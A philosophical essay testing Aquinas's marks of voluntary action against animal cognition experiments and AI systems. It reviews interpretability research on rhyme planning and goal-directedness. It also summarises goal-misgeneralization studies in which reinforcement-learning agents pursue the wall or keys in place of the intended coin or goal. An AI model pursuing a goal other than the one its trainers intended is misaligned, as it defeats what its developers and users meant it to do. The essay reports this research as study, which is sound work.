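Aquinas names four of the differences (knowledge, deliberation, mastery, and praise and blame) in *Whether there is anything voluntary in irrational animals?*, and the other articles add the rest. The others all depend on the first item in the list below, knowledge of the end as an end, because an agent without it has nothing to deliberate about. The list omits uniform behaviour because Aquinas treats it only as a sign that the other features are missing.

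- **Knowledge of the end.** A person knows the end as an end and knows how means relate to it. An animal apprehends only the thing it pursues.
- **Deliberation.** A person can weigh ends and means before acting. An animal moves at once.
- **Choice.** A person's will is open to different particular goods. Nature fixes an animal's appetite on what attracts it.
- **Self-direction.** A person intends an end, consents to an act and commands it. An animal acts on an impulse that comes from instinct.
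- **Judgment of one's own judgment.** A person can review a decision and drop it. An animal follows its judgment and cannot examine it.
- **Mastery.** A person can act or not act. An animal can do either as far as its power of movement goes, but its judgment settles which.
- **Praise and blame.** A person's act is imputable, meaning that it can count for or against him. An animal's act is not.

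## Does what is now known of animals support Aquinas?

Aquinas made the category of imperfect voluntariness for animals, so it should fit them before anyone applies it to machines. Observation could refute his claims that nature fixes an animal's appetite on one particular thing and that animals sharing a nature always act in the same way. His more basic claim, that no animal knows its end as an end, is harder to check from behaviour. Experiments on planning and on reasoning by exclusion have come closest to testing it.

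### Do jays plan their meals?

Jays, crows and related birds cache food, hiding it and coming back for it later. De Haan gives the example of Clark's nutcracker, which hides more than 30,000 pine seeds a year and recovers them over six months. Aquinas's explanation, natural inclination, could account for caching even though it looks like using a means to an end. *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)* notes that scrub-jays cache even when recovering the food brings them no reward. The jays in that study hid food as readily when they had to wait 49 hours to recover it as when they had to wait one.

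To show that a jay has more than an inclination to cache, an experimenter has to find it adjusting its caches to a need it does not yet feel. The best-known attempt is Raby and colleagues' 2007 study. On each of six days, they let California scrub-jays into one of two compartments, only one of which had food in it for the first two hours. On the sixth evening, the birds could hide food in both compartments for the first and only time, and they hid more in the one where they had gone hungry. In a second experiment, each compartment offered a different food, and the jays preferred to hide in each the food it had not offered. They had never cached there before, so they could not have been repeating a choice that had worked.

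The jays may have been planning for the next morning. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth suggested instead that jays tend to hide a food where they have not previously found it, which would spread out their supplies without any thought of the future.

Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future*, set up a test in which these two explanations predict opposite results. On nine mornings, they let each Eurasian jay into one of three compartments for 15 minutes with a bowl of peanuts or macadamia nuts, powdered so that the jay could not hide them. Each jay visited each compartment every third day, and the food alternated daily. A jay might therefore find peanuts, then macadamias, then peanuts in the same compartment, and if the pattern continued it would find macadamias there next. A jay planning for that visit would hide peanuts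 there, while a jay only spreading out its supplies would hide macadamias, which it had found there less often. About three hours after the ninth session, each bird had one chance to hide whole nuts in all three compartments.

Six jays completed the experiment, and neither planning nor spreading out explained the results well. The researchers compared 13 statistical models of where the nuts went. In the best model, which had a probability of 0.997, the caches depended on the bird and the food but not on the compartment. The best planning model had a probability of 0.0014 and the best spreading-out model 0.00001. A simpler second experiment, in which each jay found either its preferred food or an empty bowl, also favoured a model in which the compartment made no difference (0.72, against 0.16 for spreading out and 0.002 for planning).

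This does not refute the 2007 result. Amodio and colleagues used a different species and a pattern that changed from day to day, which wild jays may never encounter. They also point out that, with six birds tested once each, they could reliably detect only a very large effect. Still, their experiment leaves open whether jays plan.

The jay experiments do count against the claim that animals of one nature always act alike. All the jays hatched in 2007 and had lived in the same aviary since. Yet in the first experiment a male called Caracas hid 28 peanuts and no macadamias, while a female called Washington hid nine peanuts and seven macadamias. Another female, Quito, hid nothing, but a year later she hid 25 nuts. Different tastes or past experiences could explain this without choice, but Aquinas could then no longer use the uniformity of animal behaviour as evidence that animals lack choice.

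### Ruling things out

Aquinas conceded that a hound at a crossroads may act as if it reasoned by exclusion, so a dog that passed a test of such reasoning would not have surprised him. The important question is whether anything short of reasoning could explain its success. Huber (2026), in *Popperian Dogs*, reviews evidence that dogs can test options in their minds before they act. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called creatures with this ability "Popperian", after Karl Popper, who thought it better to let our hypotheses die in our place.

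Huber's group trained two species of parrot to pick image A over image B on a touchscreen, then tested them on four new pairs. When B, which they knew to be wrong, appeared with a new image, C, the correct choice was C. When A appeared with a new image, D, the correct choice was A. The birds then had to pick C over a new image, E, and another new image, F, over D. A bird that guessed would get all four right one time in 16. Most of the parrots succeeded, as did three of six dogs on a similar task.

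A bird that preferred novelty would fail at the third pair. But one that stuck with images it had already picked, and avoided those it had passed over, would get all four right without inference. A border collie that knew the names of more than 200 objects was asked by his owner for a toy by a name he had never heard. He went to the next room and brought the only object he did not know, which is harder to explain in this way. Huber accepts that the findings are mixed and that not all dogs perform alike.

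Experimenters usually give apes a simpler test, in which they hide food in one of two cups, show that one is empty and let the animal pick. Many species choose the other cup. *Inferential reasoning abilities in wild-caught bumblebees* describes two ways an animal could do this without deduction. It may avoid the empty cup and take the only one left, or it may treat each cup as a place where food might be, without understanding that if one is empty the other must hold the food.

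A harder version uses four cups in two pairs, with a piece of food in each pair. If one cup is shown to be empty, its partner is certain to hold food, while each cup in the other pair has an even chance. In earlier studies apes did not seem to appreciate the certain option. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* suggests that the procedure may have been too complicated for them. In that study chimpanzees searched for a single hidden piece of food, received indirect feedback on the search, and then either continued it or took a smaller piece. Their choices took account of how many cups the food could have been in, as would be expected if they recognized that their guess could be wrong.

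That comes close to judging one's own judgment, which Aquinas thought only reason could do. But a chimpanzee could also succeed by judging how likely the cup is to hold food, without thinking about its own guess.

Huber describes another experiment that bears on whether dogs understand means. Dogs watched a trained dog pull a rod with her paw, although dogs prefer to use their mouths. The observers copied the paw when her mouth was free, but used their own mouths when she had a ball in hers. They seem to have registered that she used her paw because of the ball, and so something about why an agent uses one means rather than another. Huber leaves open whether this requires any grasp of the other dog's purposes or only an evaluation of what the observers could see. The ball may instead have distracted them from the paw.

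### De Haan's repair

These experiments are the strongest evidence against Aquinas's view that animal life is narrow. No dog has a natural appetite for an image on a touchscreen, which supports De Haan's proposal to speak of a limited variety of goods instead of one. De Haan points out that corvids, the crow family, learn which birds steal and hide food differently when thieves are present. They also learn what their mates like to eat and which stored foods spoil.

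*Approaching Other Animals with Caution* keeps the estimative power but treats it as a family of abilities, from inborn responses such as sucking to tool use and new solutions to problems. All of them concern particular things as good or bad for the animal. On this account, an animal learns and follows rules but never considers a rule apart from the cases it applies to. Its action consists of an estimate that some course leads to something wanted or unwanted, together with a passion such as desire or fear. The account can therefore distinguish a wolf's hunt from a sheep's startled flight without attributing a will to the wolf.

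Conrad (2019), in *The Rational Animal and Modern Science*, agrees that Aquinas underrated some animals' ability to learn and adapt. He adds that one can still ask whether even apes are non-rational in De Haan's sense of being confined to a finite range of goods.

The repair fits the evidence much better but is also much harder to refute. If the estimative power covers every clever thing animals do, none of those acts can be evidence against Aquinas. De Haan says at the outset that he presumes no known species meets Aquinas's conditions for rational action. An opponent could accept all his examples and still question that presumption.

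*Whether to enjoy belongs to the rational creature alone* (I-II q. 11 a. 2) best supports De Haan's view that Aquinas himself described animal versions of human acts. There Aquinas uses the same two kinds of knowledge as in his account of voluntariness, and concludes that rational beings enjoy an end perfectly, animals imperfectly and other things not at all.

Aquinas answers very differently in *Whether use is to be found in irrational animals?* (I-II q. 16 a. 2). The objector says that animals use their feet to walk and their horns to strike. Aquinas replies that they do these things from instinct, without knowing how their limbs relate to these actions, and that "none but a rational animal consents and uses". This favours the standard reading, given in Catholic Treasury Network's *Consent*, that on earth only human beings consent or perform any other act of the will.

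Aquinas explains the difference between the two articles in a reply on use. Directing one thing to another is an act of reason, he says, but the senses are enough to apprehend something without reference to anything else. He therefore grants animals a lesser form of the acts that concern only an end, such as enjoying food or going to it voluntarily, but denies them the acts that involve ordering one thing to another. So De Haan is right about some of the articles, and the standard reading is right about most of those that concern means. De Haan's animal versions of choice and command are additions to Aquinas, though they may be good ones.

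### Reasons without language

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who worked in the Thomist tradition, goes further in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999). His main example is dolphins, which hunt together, learn from one another and change their tactics to suit the situation. MacIntyre argues that we can explain this only by saying that they see certain actions as ways of getting certain goods. A dolphin that acts because it sees the act as a way to get fish has a reason for acting, although it cannot state the reason. On his view, language adds the ability to ask whether a reason is a good one. Children have to learn to do this, and they could not start unless they already had simpler reasons to reflect on.

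De Haan cites the same book for the claim that nobody becomes a practical reasoner without language. This is compatible with MacIntyre's view that dolphins have reasons, because he holds that they cannot evaluate those reasons.

One reply draws on *The Intellectual Animal* (Vogler 2019), which takes up Matthew Boyle's criticism of "additive" theories of reason. These theories hold that people have the same kind of perceptions and desires as other animals, plus a separate ability to reflect on them. Boyle argues that this makes the unity of a rational animal as hard to explain as the unity of mind and body was for Descartes. He prefers a "transformative" view, on which reason changes the perceptions and desires themselves, and Vogler finds that view in Aquinas. If it is correct, we cannot work out what a dolphin has by taking a human reason and removing the reflection.

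The reply shows that any reasons a dolphin has would differ in kind from ours, but not that dolphins have none. Vogler herself quotes an early work in which Aquinas says that the estimative power "shares somewhat in reason". He adds that an animal that gives up a pleasure to win a painful victory reaches, in some measure, towards the higher appetite.

The disagreement is over one step in MacIntyre's argument. If a dolphin takes its act to lead to the fish, it knows how an act relates to an end, which Aquinas said no animal knows. If it has only learned that the act and the fish go together, as De Haan holds of animals in general, it still fits Aquinas's account of animals. We would expect the dolphin to change tactics in either case. MacIntyre argues well that a lack of language does not prove an animal has no reasons, but he does not establish that dolphins know their ends as ends.

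### Which marks can still serve as tests

Uniform behaviour can no longer serve as a test of whether an agent chooses, because reasoners often act alike and the jays varied without showing that they chose. Flexible behaviour cannot be the test either, because learning can produce a great deal of it. Animals were never literally fixed on one thing, but it is still useful to ask whether an agent can question the goods it pursues, however many there are.

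The concept of deliberation is usable here if it means more than having several options in mind. A dog that pictures two routes and follows the more attractive one has tested its options, as Huber suggests, but this requires only imagination, which Aquinas already grants to animals. To deliberate, the dog would have to compare the routes as ways of reaching a destination.

The remaining marks are knowing an end as an end, knowing how means relate to it, and judging one's own judgment. Testing for any of them requires a new situation in which habit and past reward would lead the agent to one action and a grasp of the purpose would lead it to another. Amodio and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which a record of the past conflicted with an expectation about the future, and the jays' choices followed neither. Mastery of one's acts and liability to praise or blame need no separate experiment,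 because Aquinas derives them from the other marks.

Experimenters have to test jays and chimpanzees without words. An agent that produces language can also say what it is doing and why, but this is evidence that it knows its end only if the reasons it gives helped produce the act.

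## Does an AI system act from a principle within itself?

For Aquinas, an act is voluntary only if its principle lies within the agent. A programmer who repairs a faulty program clearly meets this condition. An AI agent making the same repair may not, because developers built the system and a user told it what to fix. *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by the AI Research Group for the Centre for Digital Culture, argues that AI systems do not have agency in the way people do. The group is made up of theologians, philosophers and ethicists working at the invitation of a Vatican department.

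### Who fixes the ends

The group starts from Amazon's description of an AI agent as software that performs "self-determined tasks" to meet a "predetermined goal". It compares the agent to a travel agent, who picks the flights after the client has chosen the dates and destination. It argues that an AI system at most chooses the means to a goal set by others. Developers decide what training rewards, which algorithms and data it uses, and how the system is adjusted afterwards. A self-driving car that turns onto a side road is following its programming, even if nobody can trace the turn to a particular instruction or piece of data. The group concludes that AI systems resemble the natural bodies in Aquinas's Fifth Way, which lack intelligence but act always or nearly always in the same way and so reach the best result.

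The travel agent is an awkward comparison because he acts voluntarily even though the client sets the goal. He has taken on the job and made the client's goal his own. So a goal that comes from someone else does not by itself place the source of an act outside the one who acts.

Animals are a more serious difficulty. The group itself writes that nature gives animals their ends, as human intelligence gives machines theirs. Aquinas agrees, saying in *Question 17. The acts commanded by the will* that animals are "directed by another to act" and do not direct themselves, but he still counts their acts as imperfectly voluntary. If getting its ends from another were enough to class a thing with inanimate bodies, animals would belong there too. Even people do not choose their last end, happiness.

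The group asked whether AI has the agency that people have, and on Aquinas's terms it answers that question well, because an agent that can never question its ends is not master of its acts. But the regularity that Aquinas observed in inanimate bodies does not support the further claim that AI is like them, because he observed the same regularity in swallows and spiders. Language models are also less regular than swallows, because the software that runs them usually selects each word partly at random.

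Aquinas's rule that the inner principle of a voluntary act need not be a first principle may also allow for an inner principle in a system that developers built. In *Question 6. The voluntary and the involuntary*, he gives an example from the physics of his day, in which a heavenly body was the first cause of every alteration on earth, although a higher mover carried it from place to place. In the same way, an agent's powers of knowing and desiring are the first cause of its seeking or avoiding things, even though causes of other kinds act on them. The developers of an AI system might stand to it as the higher mover stood to the heavenly body, setting it going without doing its seeking for it. The comparison requires the system to have an inclination of its own, and some Thomists deny that a manufactured thing can have one.

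### What an artifact lacks

George (2025), in *An Aristotelian-Thomistic Discussion of the Definition of Life*, argues that an AI system has no tendency of its own to move, let alone to move itself. Natural things tend to move in certain ways because of what they are, so a magnet attracts iron but not aluminium. Artificial things only combine the tendencies of the natural things that compose them. Her example is a flashlight, in which someone has arranged battery chemicals that tend to produce electricity, a switch that tends to conduct it, and a tungsten filament that tends to glow when current passes through it. What people call the flashlight's tendency to give light belongs to the chemicals and metals and to the person who arranged them. George thinks the same is true of AI.

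This argument relies on Aristotle's idea of a substance, which is one thing in its own right, such as a horse or an oak. George says an artifact is a collection of substances. Aquinas describes this weaker sort of unity in question 17, where he says that many stones make one heap and many men one people. The stones are one by "composition or order", but considered simply they are still many. If a machine has only that kind of unity, it contains no single thing that could move itself. George adds in a note that even an artifact that produced its own new parts would not, strictly speaking, move itself.

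If George is right, an AI system has less of an inner principle than a falling stone, which has its weight by nature. His view places AI lower than the AI Research Group did, since the bodies of the Fifth Way are natural bodies.

The way current systems are built and run makes the problem of unity worse. A trained network is a very long list of numbers, which its operators can copy onto thousands of machines. One group of chips may handle requests from many users at once. A system that repairs a program also depends on separate software to open files and run tests. It is hard to say which of these, or which combination, would be the agent.

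George's argument depends entirely on the theory of substance, not on what AI systems do, so no improvement in their performance could refute it. George does point to an observable difference between plants and streetlamps. A streetlamp may switch itself on at dusk, but a plant uses some of the light it takes in to make new parts of itself. Yet her note about self-producing artifacts implies that even this difference is not decisive, because what matters is whether the parts make up one substance.

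A sceptic can reply that a sheep, too, runs because of what its nerves and muscles tend to do. Thomists answer that nerve and muscle exist in a living sheep only as parts of the sheep, so their tendencies are the sheep's own. Someone who already accepts that account of organisms has a principled reason to treat sheep and computers differently. But if an organism is also an arrangement of parts, though a far more intricate one, the flashlight example shows only that some arrangements are too simple to have inclinations.

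An animal's inclination can be its own even if people shaped it for human purposes. Breeders shaped sheepdogs to herd because shepherds wanted them to, and herding is still the dog's own inclination. The breeders could do this because they began with an animal that already chased things. George's objection to artifacts is that the makers of an AI system had no living thing, or even a single natural thing, to shape, and it does not depend on whether they wanted the system to behave as it does.

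### Timbers that build a ship

In the second book of the *Physics*, Aristotle answers people who deny that nature acts for an end on the ground that nature does not deliberate. Aquinas explains the answer in his commentary, which isidore.co publishes in English. People deliberate when they are unsure of the means, and nature's means are settled. Skilled craftsmen do not deliberate either. A writer does not stop to think how to form his letters, and a harpist who deliberated over each chord would seem a beginner. Art differs from nature because its principle lies outside the thing made, while nature's principle lies within the thing. Aquinas imagines a craftsman who could put the art of shipbuilding into the wood, so that the wood would turn into a ship by nature.

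Aquinas describes nature as a kind of divine art impressed on things, as though a shipbuilder could give his timbers something by which they would "move themselves to take the form of a ship".

Aquinas holds that natural things act from principles within them, but also that things without knowledge need something outside to direct them. These claims seem to conflict. According to *Natural Final Causality and Providence in Aquinas*, he reconciles them by holding that God directs natures toward their ends through principles he has placed in them. Outside direction is then compatible with an inner principle, as long as the director gives the thing a source of movement that becomes its own. An archer does not do this for an arrow, and a clockmaker does not do it for a clock. Although the clockmaker cuts every wheel, the brass gains no inclination to keep time.

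Developers train a neural network in a different way. Rufiner, Funes and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Human Agents*, trace the method to the perceptron of 1958, an early network that learned to classify its inputs by adjusting its settings in response to examples. Backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams introduced in 1986, made it possible to train networks with many layers. It calculates how a change in each connection would affect the network's error, then adjusts the connections to reduce that error. The strengths of these connections are called weights. A large language model has billions of them, and they are mostly random at the start. Developers choose the layout of the network, the examples and the measure of error, but nobody chooses the individual weights. To produce an agent, developers may also have the network attempt tasks many times while a training program strengthens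 whatever led to success.

In one respect, a trained network is much closer to Aquinas's timbers than a clock is. A clockmaker designs the whole clock and can explain what each wheel is for. A network's developers specify what they want it to achieve, but they don't design the internal order that develops during training. They then have to study the finished network to find out how it works, much as a biologist studies an animal.

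The likeness also fails in another respect. Aquinas's timbers would take the form of a ship by their own movement, as an acorn grows into an oak. A network does not shape itself, because a separate program compares its output with the target and rewrites its weights. Training is more like a machine that planes a hull, tests how it floats and planes it again. Developers usually stop training before they release the system, and its weights then stay the same however much people use it. If the training program were counted as part of the system, the whole would shape itself. But that whole would also include the examples and the measure of success, which the developers supplied, and it would not be the thing that later carries out a user's request.

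George could also point out that training changes only the stored values in the hardware. The transistors respond to voltages exactly as they did before, so a trained network would still be a flashlight with an enormous number of switches. But an animal's learning can be described in a similar way. When a dog comes to fear a man who has beaten it, its nerves follow the same chemical laws as before, and the main change is in how they connect. Nobody concludes that the fear is not the dog's own. The Thomist will say that the dog was already a single thing before it learned anything. Training therefore weakens the comparison between an AI system and a clock, but it does not answer the objection that the machine contains no single thing for the new inclination to belong to.

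### Execution, form and end

Whether or not that objection holds, we can ask how much of its own movement a system supplies. In *Question 18. The life of God*, Aquinas ranks living things by how fully they move themselves. He distinguishes the end for which a thing acts, the form through which it acts, and the carrying out of the act. The form is whatever in the agent gives the act its particular shape. For a fleeing sheep, the form is its perception of the wolf.

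Plants move themselves only in that they carry out their own growth. Nature determines how they grow and what the growth is for. Animals also acquire the form that guides their movement, because they act on what their senses take in. The better an animal's senses, the more it moves itself. Shellfish, which Aquinas thought had only touch, expand and contract and are scarcely above plants, but an animal that perceives things at a distance can walk to them. Animals still don't set their own ends, because that takes reason, the ability to understand how means are proportioned to an end. People set most of their ends but not the last one, and only God has nothing determined for him by another.

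Aquinas meant this ranking for living things. Applying it to machines means comparing how they are organized, without assuming that they move themselves in his strict sense.

A thermostat carries out its own switching, since the heating can come on when nobody is home. But it senses only the temperature and has one fixed response to it, while the householder decides how warm the room should be. In older mechanical thermostats, a metal strip bends as it warms and straightens as it cools, much like the movement of Aquinas's shellfish. A thermostat therefore ranks with the plants or just above them.

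A chess program does more, because its moves depend on the position and it can find good replies in positions its programmers never saw. If it learned by playing against itself, it also acquired its standards for rating positions that way. This resembles the way an animal acts on a form received through the senses. The program's end is always to win. The AI Research Group's remark that in AI "the ends are never at stake, only the means" fits a chess program exactly and, on Aquinas's account, fits a lion equally well.

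An AI agent's behaviour depends on a much wider range of things than a chess program's does, such as error messages, search results and the contents of files, and it changes course as these come in. In this respect it resembles an animal at least as much as the chess program does. Nature implants the sheep's ends and programmers build in the chess program's aim of winning, but a user gives an agent a new goal with each request, stated in a sentence.

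In question 17, Aquinas says that a command moves someone by "intimation", that is, by telling him what to do. An archer moves an arrow without telling it anything. A user who writes "repair this program" at least uses the form of a command, though the system may not receive it as one. A human servant who carries out a command acts voluntarily because his own will adopts it. An AI agent has nothing Aquinas would recognize as a will, but training has given it a standing tendency to do what users ask, and the request triggers that tendency. The request is then less like the archer's shot than like a stag that rouses an appetite the lion already has. This seems to be the best reason for placing the source of an agent's activity within the agent, but it assumes that the tendency belongs to the system, which George denies.

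AI agents also set intermediate goals. An agent asked to repair a program may decide to find which test fails and then reproduce the fault on a smaller example, although neither the user nor the developer mentioned these steps. This resembles the highest degree of self-movement that Aquinas allows to creatures, since people too set intermediate ends under a last end they did not choose. For Aquinas, though, that degree requires knowing how means relate to an end, and a list of steps does not prove such knowledge. Judged only by how its activity is organized, an AI agent ranks with animals, and it reaches the human degree only if it understands why the steps lead to the goal.

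### Must a self-mover be alive?

Aquinas would reject this comparison at the outset, because he holds that only living things move themselves. In the first article of the question on God's life, he says that an animal is alive as long as it moves of itself and dead once only something else can move it. Other things are called living only "by a similitude". People call a stream "living water", for example, because it seems to move itself, although its movement comes from whatever produced it. A Thomist can say the same of AI, which is not alive and so only appears to move itself.

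This argument is circular on its own. Aquinas recognizes living things by their self-movement, so to know that an AI system is not alive, we would first have to know that it does not move itself. George avoids the circle by starting from the claim that AI is an artifact, so the conclusion depends entirely on the artifact argument.

Aquinas offers another way out of the circle when he says that, in this lower world, nothing has life without the powers of nourishment and generation. AI systems have neither power, and technicians replace their parts when they wear out. But Aquinas explains that bodies need nourishment because they perish, and he exempts imperishable beings from the rule. George makes the same point against biologists who define life by nutrition or reproduction. Aristotle and Aquinas ascribe life to God, who takes no nourishment, so they cannot have defined life by nutrition.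 The lack of nourishment therefore shows that an AI system is not an organism, but not that only organisms can move themselves.

The philosopher David Oderberg, whom George discusses, defines life by a kind of activity that begins and ends in the agent and is for the agent's sake. Edward Feser gives the example of an animal digesting a meal, which keeps the animal alive. An AI agent that repairs a program clearly fails this test, since the repaired program is for the user. George thinks that Oderberg and Feser, who call this kind of activity "immanent", have misread Aristotle's term. For Aristotle, an immanent activity such as seeing perfects the agent without yielding any product, whereas nutrition yields new flesh. Plants have no immanent activities in Aristotle's sense, so the test would then exclude plants as well as machines.

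Oderberg's idea still holds after the correction, whatever we call it. A sheep that runs from a wolf saves itself, and a plant that turns toward the light feeds itself. It is hard to name anything that is good for an AI system in this way without referring to what somebody wants from it. Aquinas's definition of the voluntary does not require that an act benefit the agent, and people often act for others. But his account of animal appetite assumes that the animal's inclinations suit its nature, and this is a real difference between a sheep and an AI agent.

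A defender of artificial agency would most likely answer that none of this bears on where an act comes from. The AI Research Group blames the popularity of such views partly on functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role between inputs, outputs and other states. A functionalist can say that a system acts from a principle within it when its internal states explain what it does, whatever it is made of and whoever assembled it. Engineers worked along similar lines before language models existed. Rufiner and colleagues describe cybernetics, the study of regulation and feedback that Norbert Wiener named in 1948. Its pioneers Ashby and Walter built the Homeostat and the *Machina Speculatrix*, machines that used simple circuits to adapt their behaviour. Such a machine acts, registers the effect on its surroundings and adjusts, and cyberneticists thought machines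 and organisms shared this loop. Rufiner and colleagues nonetheless deny that language models have intentions.

A defender could imagine that chemists put together a sheep molecule by molecule, and that it ran from wolves as other sheep do. If its flight is voluntary, then a thing can have a maker and still move itself. Denying that its flight is voluntary would mean that two sheep that no examination could tell apart differ in whether they move themselves, which is hard to believe. The Thomist's best course is to accept that the flight is voluntary and say that the chemists, like a sheep's parents, only prepared matter in which a real substance came to be. That answer is reasonable, but it means that "artifact" can no longer refer simply to a thing's history. The Thomist now has to say what kind of organization makes many parts into one substance, and why no machine could have it. The obvious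 candidate is a thing's ability to make and maintain its own parts, but George has said that this would not be enough in an artifact.

Showing that an AI system acts from a principle within itself would not show that it acts voluntarily. For Aquinas, a falling stone also has the principle of its movement within it, but its fall is not voluntary because the stone has no knowledge of an end. Complicated inner workings would not make up for that lack of knowledge. A functionalist who shows that an AI agent's behaviour comes from its own internal states would therefore also have to show that some of those states amount to apprehending the thing it pursues, as a sheep does, before the behaviour could count as even imperfectly voluntary.

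## Does an AI system apprehend its goal?

Aquinas thought that an animal has to perceive what it pursues, as a lion perceives a stag, but need not understand that it has a goal. To meet this lower standard, an AI system would need at least an inner state that represents what it pursues and steers the system toward it. Researchers have found some such states. Aquinas would have required more, because he thought that perceiving a thing means taking in its form without its matter, and he argued that stone and metal cannot do this.

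### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game. They used reinforcement learning, a reward-based method that developers may also use to train AI agents. The agent starts each level at the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns points (10) only when it touches a coin. During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

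The agent's goal was not the coin. It might have been the wall, which stood beside the coin in every training level, or simply to move further right. To find out, the researchers built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached such a wall 114 times and kept moving right every time.

The agent had two parts. The "actor" picks the moves, and the "critic" estimates how much reward the current situation is likely to bring. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent stood just left of the wall, and a coin in view made no discernible difference to them. During training the critic's estimates shape the actor, but afterwards the actor picks its moves without them. So the critic rated one place highly while the actor tended to run straight past it. Aquinas's sheep, by contrast, runs because of what it registers about the wolf.

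Moving further right does not by itself show that the CoinRun agent apprehends an end, since a falling stone also moves in a direction. Unlike a stone, the agent adjusts its moves to the enemies and obstacles it detects, but these are things in its way. To apprehend an end, it would have to detect something it was going to, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it did.

Two of the other agents behaved more like animals. One learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. When the researchers offered it a yellow gem and a red line instead, it usually went to the gem (89% of the time, in 102 runs), so it was navigating to an object wherever the object was. The other earned reward only for opening chests, each of which required a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening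 the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its keys that the game displays in a corner of the screen.

An agent that pursues the wrong thing may still apprehend it. A reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick perceives the chick and, on Aquinas's account, feeds it voluntarily. Langosco and colleagues point out that people care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible, although evolution selected for descendants. The experiments show that we cannot infer an agent's end from the reward its trainers chose, and that the end depends on how varied the training was. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to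 reach coins anywhere in the level. That agent's movements follow the coin, but we cannot tell from its behaviour alone whether anything inside it represents the coin.

### Rhymes settled in advance

Language models are easier to examine, because researchers can read and change their activations, the numbers that the network computes as it works through a text. A model writes one word or part of a word at a time. A rhyming couplet is a good test of whether it has an end beyond the next word, because the last word of the second line has to rhyme with a word that came much earlier.

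In 2025 Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports that representations of rhyming words such as "rabbit" were already active at the break between the lines, though the researchers had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought. When they suppressed these representations and put in a different word, the second line ended differently. The same change at other points in the text had no effect.

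The model represented "rabbit" before it wrote the line that ends with that word, which fits Aquinas's remark that an end is last in execution and first in intention. For Aquinas, though, an end also explains the steps that lead to it. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* builds this into its definition of planning, under which a single representation must help to cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this definition in simple cases. A representation of "accountant" leads them to write "an" instead of "a", and removing it changes what they write. With couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

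The effect also appears in other companies' models. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several language models and describes planning circuits that parallel those in Haiku. But a model can also contain information about a rhyme without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models of many sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained simple classifiers (probes) on 1,000 couplets to predict the final rhyme from the activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, the probes did much better at the line break than at the words that followed. The researchers then swapped in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the finished lines took the new rhyme. In every other model, the swap at the line break had almost no effect, and the rhyme depended throughout on the last word of the first line.

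The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. Still, the contrast with the other models is clear, and Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five small components that carry the rhyme from the end of the first line to the line break. An intervention like this is needed to show that information affects what a model does, because a probe shows only that the information is present.

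### A goal on a map

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model pursuing a larger end than a rhyme, in a case closer to the lion and the stag. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, move step by step across a grid of walls and open squares to a goal square. The model received the whole grid as text. On seven-by-seven grids, 97% of its moves were the best available, and on fifteen-by-fifteen grids, 79% were. It did equally well when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, so it was not relying on a fixed tendency such as moving right.

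In another version, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. They conjecture that its training text had associated keys with progress in games. The model's attraction to the key when there is no door looks similar to the behavior of Aquinas's bird, which picks up straw without seeing what straw is for.

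Arghal and colleagues also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The probes located the goal only roughly, but their average error was less than two squares, even on the largest grids. 58% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. We would expect this of a system that acts on what it has registered, as a lion does when it misjudges where the stag is.

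The evidence that the map steers the model is weaker. Changing the activations in a single layer, at the kind of position where the probes had read the map, did not affect the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers altered every layer at once, and only at the words describing the grid or just before the model gave its move. They conclude that the causal link has yet to be established. So the clearest proof that an inner state steers a language model concerns single words, and the evidence that a representation of something to reach does so is still only correlational.

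### Agency without an inner life

Some researchers measure the pursuit of a goal from behaviour alone. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path through a grid. Either an agent was heading for some goal, or a "device" was following a fixed rule that settles its move from each square. The probability of the path on each explanation is a sum over the possible goals or rules:

P(path | agent) = Σ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

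P(path | device) = Σ P(path | rule) × P(rule)

If the sum for the agent is larger, a goal explains the path better than a rule does. In the researchers' test, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a system was an agent when it went reliably to the place where the goal used to be. The probability was 0.07 for a system that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started somewhere else. The method therefore distinguishes a system with the wrong goal from one with no goal, though the researchers warn that the sums soon become too large to calculate.

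Arghal and colleagues describe two related measures. MacDermott and colleagues (2024) measure how well we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it is trying to maximize something. Everitt and colleagues (2025) measure goal-directedness relative to a system's abilities, so that incompetence does not count as a lack of purpose, and they found that language models' goal-directedness differed from their performance. A weakness of all these measures is that several goals can often explain the same behaviour equally well.

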